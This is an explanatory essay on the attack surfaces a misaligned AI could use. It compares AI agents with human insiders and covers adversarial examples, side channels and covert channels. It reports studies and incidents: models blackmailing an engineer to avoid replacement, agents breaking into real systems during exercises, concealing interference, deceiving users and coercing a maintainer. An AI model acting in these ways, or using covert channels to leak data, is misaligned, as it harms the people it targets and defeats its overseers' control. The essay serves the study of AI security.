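# The attack surfaces a misaligned advanced AI could exploit

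## What an attack surface is and what a misaligned AI is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Engineers developed the idea in the early 2000s for software attacked by people. AI researchers have since studied a different adversary, a capable AI system that is misaligned, meaning that it acts towards goals its developers or users did not intend.

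### Four terms and one mail server

An email server stores people's messages and delivers them when users log in. Its attack surface includes everything an outsider can send to it or get out of it, such as the commands it accepts, the network connection that carries them, the settings file it reads at start-up, and the log it writes. These would be part of the attack surface even if the program had no flaws. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, such as a command that opens a stranger's mailbox without checking the password.

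A *channel* is a path along which information passes in or out. For the mail server, it might be the network connection or a file that another program can also open. For an AI, the term also includes paths that nobody designed for the purpose but that let its outputs affect things outside it. Security researchers call some of these covert channels.

A *threat model* describes what a system's owner wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can know and do. Two owners with identical servers can have different threat models if one is worried about strangers on the internet and the other about one of their own administrators.

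A Windows flaw from 2002 shows why it is useful to distinguish a vulnerability from the channels that lead to it. The component that displayed web documents lacked a check on its input, which let an attacker run programs with the victim's rights. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003), the first formal treatment of attack surfaces, describes two attacks on this flaw, one through a web page and the other through an email. Blocking the email would have left the flaw exploitable through the web page. Microsoft's patch removed the flaw but left both channels open, so attackers could still use them to reach another flaw.

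### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was safer than the last. He and his colleagues counted opportunities for attack, which are features of a running system that attackers tend to target, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in them. They didn't count bugs because a bug count misses the bugs nobody has found, "perhaps the very one" that an attacker will use, and treats trivial and ruinous bugs alike. Counting public security warnings is no better, because it ignores how a particular machine is set up.

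Howard had drawn up 17 such features from the history of attacks on Windows, and the joint paper added three. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the score. An open network socket adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after the team had worked through Microsoft's security checklist. Windows 2000 went from 342.2 to 305.1. These drops were expected, because the checklist mostly switches off features that add to the score. The Code Red worm, which spread widely in 2001, gives better evidence that a lower score means better security, because it did not affect machines in the locked-down state.

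The paper acknowledges that two systems can get the same total score while being exposed in different ways, for example if one has many open sockets and no weak accounts and the other has the reverse. The three also thought nobody should compare a Windows score with a Linux one, because the threat models differ. Howard drew the list's features from past attacks, so it doesn't account for kinds of attack that nobody has yet made.

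### Three resources and three totals

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, set out to do without both the expert and the history. They described a system as a machine that exchanges data with its environment, and asked which of its resources an attacker could use to send data in or get data out. They arrived at three kinds:

- *Methods* are the procedures in the program's code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send it out (exit points). A procedure also counts if it gets outside data second-hand, from another procedure.
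- *Channels* are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- *Data* here means items that persist between runs and that both the program and the attacker can reach, such as files, cookies and database records.

They then proved that if one system has all of another's resources and at least one more, every potential attack on the smaller system is also possible on the larger, and the larger is open to additional attacks. The proof is short because a potential attack is defined broadly, as any sequence of steps in which data crosses the boundary. Still, the theorem gives developers the simple rule that each feature they add enlarges the attack surface.

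Resources differ in how much they matter, so each gets a ratio of damage potential to effort. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. *Network Attack Surface*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reproduces a scale for two mail servers that scores full control of the machine ("root") as 5 and a logged-in user's privilege as 3. Access open to anyone scores 1, and access that requires a login scores 3. The ratio is therefore 5/1, or 5, for a method that runs as root and that anyone can call, and 3/3, or 1, for one that runs with a user's privilege and requires a login.

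Adding up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data gives three totals, which Manadhata and colleagues write as

⟨ Σ ratio(methods), Σ ratio(channels), Σ ratio(data) ⟩

They measured two mail servers in wide use, Courier-IMAP and Cyrus, each with about 33,000 or 34,000 lines of relevant code:

| Mail server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
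| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Courier's total is 36% higher than Cyrus's for methods and 8% higher for data, but Cyrus's total for channels is 44% higher than Courier's. Judging which server is safer from these totals requires a threat model. For a similar split between two file-transfer servers, the paper recommends deciding which dimension carries the most risk and choosing the server on that basis. By the same reasoning, an owner who fears that an intruder will take over the whole machine should prefer Cyrus, and one who mainly wants few ways to connect should prefer Courier.

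There is moderate evidence that the totals track real security. In a survey of 20 experienced system administrators, most agreed with the three dimensions and with the ratio, but their answers on whether a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates damage were not statistically significant. Manadhata and Wing (2011) also reported, in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox reduced the measured surface, as they should if the measure tracks security.

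### What the totals leave out

A program with a large total may still have few vulnerabilities. Nobody can reliably predict where flaws lie, so the metric rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every method has one. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and Manadhata and Wing call the choice of numbers subjective. Sums can hide extremes as well. A system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores higher than a system with one entry point of ratio 999, although most people would rather defend the first. One defence is that similar programs rarely differ this much, which is fair for two mail servers but less reassuring for anything unusual.

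When Manadhata and colleagues measured real servers, they captured only part of the attack surface they had defined, even for a program of about 30,000 lines whose source code they had. They could find no tool to identify the procedures that handle outside data indirectly, so they counted only those that handle it directly. They found channels and data items by watching default installations run.

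The most serious omission is the way weaknesses chain together. Zhang and colleagues describe a small campus network in which an outsider can reach the web server, and from there the mail server. Only the mail server can get through the inner firewall to the administrator's machine, which is the one worth protecting. Adding up the attack surfaces of the 25 classroom computers makes sense, since more machines mean more exposure. But adding up the surfaces along the attacker's path is misleading, because an extra machine in the way raises the total even though it gives the attacker more work to do.

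They address this by converting each program's attack surface into a relative probability that the program has an exploitable flaw nobody knows about (0.384 for Courier and 0.273 for Cyrus in one example). They then combine these probabilities according to whether the attacker needs every step to succeed or just one. If two independent steps each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is only 16%. The figures are meant for comparison, and they acknowledge that the absolute values mean little. For simplicity, their model leaves out human error, phishing and other deception of staff, though a step of that kind could start or shorten a chain of attack steps.

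*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 papers, articles and reports that contained the phrase "attack surface". Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. Another 48 offered definitions, no two of them the same. The review sorted the definitions that other writers had cited into six themes, some of which can hardly describe the same thing. One defines the surface as the vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. Another defines it as the barriers that keep attackers out. Theisen and colleagues treat the 2003 definition as the canonical one. It is also much the safer choice when the adversary is capable, because it includes places where nobody has found a flaw yet.

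### Misalignment, misuse and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, classifies the ways AI could do severe harm by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In *misuse*, the adversary is the user, who deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker has a model help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, there is no adversary. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools over many steps) running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no way of knowing that the line needed maintenance. The paper treats structural risks separately, as harms that arise from many people and systems interacting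 and that no single one of them could have prevented.

The definition depends on the word "knowingly", which has a very broad meaning here. An AI "knows" a reason for its output if the reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the AI could not put it into words. Suppose a chatbot jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the harm comes from a fact outside the system. A loan-screening model that marks down applicants from a minority group, by contrast, counts as misaligned even without any plotting. The systems most relevant to the study of attack surfaces are those that pursue an unintended goal over many steps, because they might benefit from getting around the rules.

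Shah and colleagues trace such goals to two sources. The developers may reward the wrong thing, which is called specification gaming. Or the AI may learn a goal that fits everything it saw in training but differs from the intended one in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one of their scenarios, a company rewards a coding system for each of its changes that goes into use, and the system learns to get changes into use instead of writing good code. This puts it in conflict with reviewers, who want to keep bad code out.

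None of this requires malice. In another of their scenarios, an AI helps plan a new city. It chooses one layout for every neighbourhood, persuades the planners to accept it, fabricates polls that show public support and hides complaints. It believes that it is acting in people's interest and that they would agree "if they knew better". A defender would have to deal with the fake polls and hidden complaints just as if the AI wished the city harm.

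These categories can overlap. A misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help it, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, groups unreliability and loss of control together as "malfunctions". That grouping has some merit for defenders. Researchers at Princeton point out in *RFC AI Agent Security* that an agent can threaten security without being misaligned, because it often behaves differently when given the same task twice. But error and misalignment are still worth separating when the subject is attack, because a system whose goal lies behind a particular defence may keep trying to get past it, while one that errs at random will not.

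### When the AI is the adversary

Much of AI security concerns attacks on the AI. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists hostile data that steers a model, tampering with its training data, and planted backdoors. It also lists the risk that even an uncompromised model may threaten security, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account on its mail server so that it can answer customers. To protect the agent, the company would look at the agent's inbox, since any incoming message might be an attempt to manipulate it. If the company wants to protect itself from the agent, it has to look at what the agent can reach: the server's commands, other people's mail, and the customers and colleagues who read what the agent writes.

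The classical metric only partly helps with this second task. Manadhata and Wing made it independent of the attacker's capabilities and behaviour, which is sensible because a developer has to compare designs before knowing who will attack them. But effort in their ratio means the work of acquiring access rights, and the company has already given the agent some of those, which is why Shah and colleagues would treat an AI as an untrusted insider. A capable agent might also find ways to act that nobody has listed among the methods, channels and data. So the questions are what the attack surfaces are when the AI is the attacker rather than the target, and how fully anyone can identify them in advance.

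## How a misaligned AI differs from hackers, malware and human insiders

A company that gives an AI agent an account on its mail server already has to worry about hackers, self-spreading malware and its own staff. A misaligned agent would have a login, as an employee does, but it could also run in many copies at once, as malware can, and try something else when an attempt failed, as a good hacker would.

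### Four adversaries compared

The table describes typical cases. Real attackers often mix the types, for example when a hacker bribes an employee.

| | Outside hacker | Self-spreading malware | Human insider | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Only what any outsider has | None until it infects a machine | Whatever the job requires | Whatever its developers or users gave it |
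| Knowledge of the system | Pieced together from outside | What its author built in | Detailed, including security routines | Broad technical knowledge, plus what it reads at work |
| Speed | Human, helped by tools | Machine | Human | Machine, for many technical tasks |
| Copies | One person or a team | Very many | One, perhaps with accomplices | As many as the computing power allows |
| Ability to change plans | High | Little or none | High | High, but weaker at judging opponents |
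| Response to deterrence | Partial, since hackers may be anonymous or abroad | None | Strong for most people | Uncertain |

DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a US military guide, points out that ordinary access controls do not stop insiders, because insiders already have access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares human and AI insiders, adds that insiders understand the organisation and its security, and may have authority over other people. An AI agent picks up some of this knowledge from the documents and messages it handles.

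A misaligned AI differs from a human insider mainly in speed and number. ISACA, an association of IT security and audit professionals, stresses in *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* that AI agents work through the night and can multiply instantly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. They did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all skills a human spy needs.

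Human employees differ in character, but copies of one model all come from the same training, so an unintended goal in one is probably present in the rest, even if they don't all act on it. Copies can also act together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Malware can also spread widely, but it can't devise a new approach. The Code Red worm, for example, couldn't look for another way into a Windows machine that was locked down.

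Deterrence works on people because they have something to lose. The standards attached to the US government's 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy* list deterring employees as one purpose of an insider threat programme. Employees with security clearances sign agreements acknowledging that their activity on government networks could be used against them in criminal or administrative proceedings. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model playing a stock trader acted on an inside tip, although it had information that management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. Most people would see that they could be fired for this, but Martin and Mercer argue that it would not be obvious to a language model.

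### The official definition of insider risk

The 2012 policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The US Department of Commerce defines *insider risk* in nearly the same words. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) reduces the definition to two elements: authorised access to something that matters, and an action that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

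The definition therefore covers more than treachery. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes the employee who sends a sensitive document to a competitor by mistyping an email address, as well as the one who leaks secrets for revenge. Martin and Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They say the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". But the word "betrays" invites argument about what a model intends. The advantage of the US definition is that nobody needs to settle this before taking precautions.

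Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argue that AI models now meet both elements. As evidence of access, they note that the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has put AI models on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil service, and the agents they build with it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues also cite reports that the National Security Agency uses AI models to look for exploitable flaws, and that the military uses AI systems to identify and rank targets in live operations. The classified networks are better evidence of privileged access than the number of GenAI.mil users, which measures how widely the department has spread AI but not how much any one model can reach.

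The memo's evidence of damaging action comes mostly from research settings, where models have disclosed information without permission, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that does this in a controlled test may not do it in use. They also count ordinary mistakes as damaging action, such as accidentally disclosing secret material. This makes their case stronger but less interesting, because any AI that handles secrets and sometimes errs then meets the official definition. An agency therefore has reason to treat such an AI as an insider even if misaligned behaviour never occurs outside a laboratory.

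The wording of the rules is another difficulty. The 2012 policy refers to "any person", and a 2017 law quoted in the *NITAM Briefing Script*, a US Department of Defense training text, refers to "a person". Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing programmes may not cover AI models at all.

### Are the two kinds of insider "functionally indistinguishable"?

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is right about consequences, since a leaked file does the same damage whether a person or an AI leaked it. An agency that guards its files against staff but not against the AI agents that read them has left a gap in its security.

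The phrase is a much poorer guide to what a defender should do next. Vetting a person means looking into their past, finances and foreign contacts, none of which has a clear equivalent for a model. Legal penalties also have no obvious deterrent effect on a model. An employer can dismiss a disloyal employee, but after finding one misaligned copy of a model, it has to suspect every other copy. The memo itself distinguishes models from people when it suggests that models may pose a higher risk because no programme is watching for them.

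In the RUSI commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer write that most AI systems have less scope than human insiders for sabotage or violence because they have little ability to act directly on physical objects. More capable robots are narrowing this gap.

Some differences favour the defender. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and it searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It also re-ran the models from chosen moments with altered evidence to see whether they would act differently, which no security service can do with a suspected spy.

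*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report separately on AI misbehaviour and on human insiders. Companies would assess means, motive and opportunity in both cases, but with different evidence. For staff, evidence of motive comes from vetting and records of security violations. For a model, it comes from staged temptations, logs of past misbehaviour and studies of the model's internal workings.

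In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and argues that defenders mostly don't need to know whether humans or AIs are in charge of it. This is persuasive for monitoring, since much of the same equipment would catch both a criminal using an AI and an AI acting alone. It is less persuasive for deterrence, because a court can threaten only the coalition's human members.

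### Means, motive and opportunity inside four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, applies the same three terms to AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Means* are the harmful actions the agents could take, *motive* is whether they might attempt them, and *opportunity* is whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards. The harm in question is a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

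METR judged motive largely by what agents had already done and what their training rewarded. Motive in this sense does not require resentment or a secret plan. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

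METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so its findings about these limits will go out of date first.

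The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. Any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and each could redact facts about itself. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These arrangements are more likely to have made the report too mild than too alarming.

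### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence about motive comes from the "agentic misalignment" experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, which placed 16 leading models in fictional companies. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary, each model had a harmless goal, such as serving American interests, and could access invented sensitive information and send email. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the scenario that drew the most attention. The model learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

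Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. These results suggest that it may be hard to deter an AI the way one deters an employee, because the prospect of replacement, the closest thing a model faces to dismissal, set off the harmful behaviour.

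It is uncertain how much this shows about ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, when a real workplace would usually offer other options. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment in its own assessment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, later added to the doubt in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that Claude treated the test prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

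But Kutasov and colleagues traced the behaviour to a real gap in safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat. The model therefore had little to guide it when it used tools as an agent, and this would have been true in a real company as well as the invented one.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, excluding evaluations designed to elicit misalignment. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone.

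One real incident resembles the blackmail scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. So it is no longer plausible that agents break rules or coerce people only when researchers corner them. But the 96% figure is the rate of blackmail once a model is cornered, and nobody has measured how often models are cornered in real use.

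Newer models do far better on the original test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. But a perfect score can mislead if developers have trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic did not train those later models on such scenarios, so their scores are stronger evidence, although their training data may still have included text about the test, which had become famous.

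Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers for new failures. In one invented scenario, a model working as a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run, and no other model did so. Models much more often interfered openly and told the team what they had done, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

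These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and had refined the scenario against some models more than others. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs also included a remark that it might be in a test. The results are still evidence against the idea that better scores on the blackmail test mean the wider problem has gone away.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only once deployed. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition, so it doesn't show how many misaligned agents behave this way. Anthropic found the blackmail in Claude Opus 4 by testing, but did not find the behaviour that led to the 2026 break-ins.

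### Breaking rules to finish a task

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal evidence, which makes it hard to describe the misaligned AI in these cases as an adversary.

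Anthropic blamed recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran it with clearer signs that the setting was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but went on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

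The models were plainly adversaries to the organisations whose systems they entered, since they were capable intruders whatever their reasons. They are harder to classify from Anthropic's side. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from intentional ones, who act for personal gain or out of a grievance. The Claude models had neither motive. Yet CISA's examples of negligence are people who lose a storage device or let a stranger follow them through a door, while these models worked for hours to get into systems they had no right to enter.

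The word fits when working out an attack surface, because an agent can reach the same openings whether it is pursuing a secret goal or trying too hard to complete an exercise. In both cases, it may try another opening when one fails. The word is less useful for predicting what the agent will do afterwards. An AI with a hostile long-term goal would have reason to hide what it had done and keep its access for later, while these models stayed within the exercise. This difference is only a rough guide, because METR has also found agents lying about their work simply to appear to have finished it.

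The difference matters most in choosing a remedy. Telling an agent exactly which systems it may touch takes almost no effort and could prevent an incident like the one with Opus 4.7. It would do little to stop an agent whose own goal required access to off-limits systems, and Mythos 5's persistence is a reason not to rely on such instructions even when the agent has no such goal.

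## Threat models that fix the attack surface in advance

An agent that tries another way in whenever one fails is hard to reason about because the defender doesn't know what it will try next. One response is to decide, before starting the analysis, what the attacker can do. The threat model then has a *fixed surface*, and the analysis leaves out anything outside it.

The owner of a mail server might assume that attackers can send it any commands they like over the network, but can't enter the building or bribe an administrator. The owner can then replace "the server is secure", which is too vague to test, with a claim about a definite set of attacks, such as "no sequence of network commands opens a mailbox without the password". A mathematician might be able to prove this claim for every sequence, including those nobody has thought of, and a hacker could refute it with a single example. The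 owner could also compare two servers by testing them against the same set of attacks.

### Small changes to a picture

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "stop sign". In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. These altered pictures are the best-known kind of *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

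Most research on defences has held the attacker to one rule. The attacker gets an ordinary picture x, which is a long list of pixel values, and may replace it with x′ only if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two pictures, and ε is the bound. The subscript p sets how distance is measured. If p is 2, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If p is ∞, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker looks for the x′ within the bound that makes the classifier's answer as wrong as possible.

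Researchers usually test a defence by searching for harmful changes to the input and counting the errors. But a search that finds no harmful change doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that later attacks showed 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. These refutations were possible because everyone was working with the same rule about which changes an attacker could make. The rule also lets researchers check the tests themselves. If a defence seems to do better against an attacker who knows its inner workings than against one who doesn't, the test is faulty, because the better-informed attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge.

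A *robustness certificate* avoids relying on any particular attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a new one that works by voting. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, has the original classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the winning label comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then the vote comes out the same for every x′ whose distance from x (with p = 2) is less than

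R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies come out as "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which isn't enough to overturn a clear majority. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.

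The theorem assumes nothing about how the original classifier works, and it covers changes that nobody has tried. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label was wrong. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the voting figures can't support a larger guarantee, because for any change bigger than R, some classifier with the same figures would give a different answer. The classifier in use may or may not be vulnerable just beyond R, since the certificate doesn't cover changes of that size.

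Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show what certificates cost in 2019:

| Distance | Pictures labelled correctly, with a certificate to that distance | Unaltered pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise extends the certificates to larger changes in a picture, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. Five years later, *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described the method as the state of the art for this measure of distance.

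### Attackers who ignore the bound

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would be limited by such a bound. They found this constraint in well over fifty papers, many of them presented as contributions to security. They looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This is easier and more reliable than the usual example in the literature, in which the sign is altered so subtly that the car misreads it, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Spammers who send pictures to get past a filter make them from scratch, so they don't have to keep them similar to an original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video heavily to evade a copyright detector, because the viewers are complicit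 and don't mind the cropping.

Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks almost the same, but the change is usually large by any of these measures.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the problem with the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it under the rule it was designed for, which let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues instead required only that the digit stay readable, and the defence failed completely when they altered the background. Even drawing a random line across the picture worked after a median of six tries.

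None of this contradicts the earlier result, since the defence did hold up, as far as anyone could tell, against attackers who kept to the bound. But a result can be correct within a threat model that doesn't match the world, and checking the result again won't reveal the mismatch. A certificate makes the claim about attacks within the bound much more reliable, but it gives attackers no reason to stay within that bound.

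Defending against the wrong threat model can make a system less secure. Many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues reviewed caused systems to misread more ordinary pictures. An attacker who submitted ordinary pictures until one was misread would therefore have beaten the defended system more easily than the undefended one.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues on part of this. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect one. In one comparison, a defence that reduced ordinary accuracy was worth having only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible use of a bounded model because it turns a vague worry into a figure that people can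 debate, although the figure applies only to attackers of the specified kind.

### An attacker who controls the network

Cryptographers have long assumed a much more powerful attacker. A cryptographic protocol is a set sequence of messages by which, for example, a mail program and a mail server prove their identities to each other and agree on a secret key. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed analysing protocols as if the attacker ran the whole network. The Dolev–Yao attacker can read, block, alter and redirect every message, and can send new ones under anyone's name, but it can't break the ciphers.

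The model treats messages as formal expressions and encryption as a box that only the right key opens. Write {m}ₖ for a message m locked with key k, where the same key locks and unlocks it. The attacker starts with some set of known items and can add to it by rules such as these:

- From {m}ₖ and k, it can obtain m.
- From m and k, it can make {m}ₖ.
- From a message with two parts, it can obtain each part.

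No rule lets the attacker derive a message m from its encrypted form {m}ₖ without the key. A secret is safe if the attacker can never add it to the set of messages it knows, whatever messages it exchanges with the honest participants. The attacker has infinitely many possible moves, but they all follow from a short list of rules, so it is possible to prove that none of them reveals the secret. *Formal verification* uses software to construct or check such proofs.

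The model is meant to expose flaws inside the fixed attack surface, and it has been very productive. For example, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a well-known protocol in 1978, and 17 years later Gavin Lowe showed that an attacker could use it to impersonate someone without breaking any cipher. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding a name to one of its messages.

The model doesn't help if the cipher itself is weak. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of the cryptography that protects the internet was weak. The model also leaves out the computer that runs the cipher. It treats decryption as a single step that takes no time, but on a real machine decryption takes slightly longer for some keys and messages than for others.

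In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that an attacker could recover an entire secret key by carefully measuring how long computations took. Security researchers already knew that timing could leak some information, though it was natural to assume the amount was small. RSA, one of the systems at risk, was already in wide use. Leaks of this kind, which come from the way a machine carries out a computation, are called *side channels*. The attack didn't make the mathematical problem behind RSA any easier, and a proof that assumed an unbreakable cipher was still valid, but it didn't describe a computer whose response times an attacker could measure.

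Kocher concluded that designers should study any channel that can carry information out of a secure area as a potential risk. This is good advice, but it gives up the main advantage of a fixed surface, because nobody can list every such channel and check it.

### Programs that leak on purpose

The computers Kocher studied leaked secrets by accident. More than twenty years earlier, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described a program that leaks them deliberately. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it can't pass the data to whoever owns the program. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. It is closer to the problem of a misaligned AI than the image or network models are, because the untrusted program is already inside the system, doing useful work on data the customer chose to give it.

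He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might use storage, such as a file that its owner can read later. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by hiding information in the amount. Or it might use what he called a *covert channel*, one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as its effect on how busy the computer is. Another program on the same machine could notice the changes in speed. (Later researchers widened the term to include storage.)

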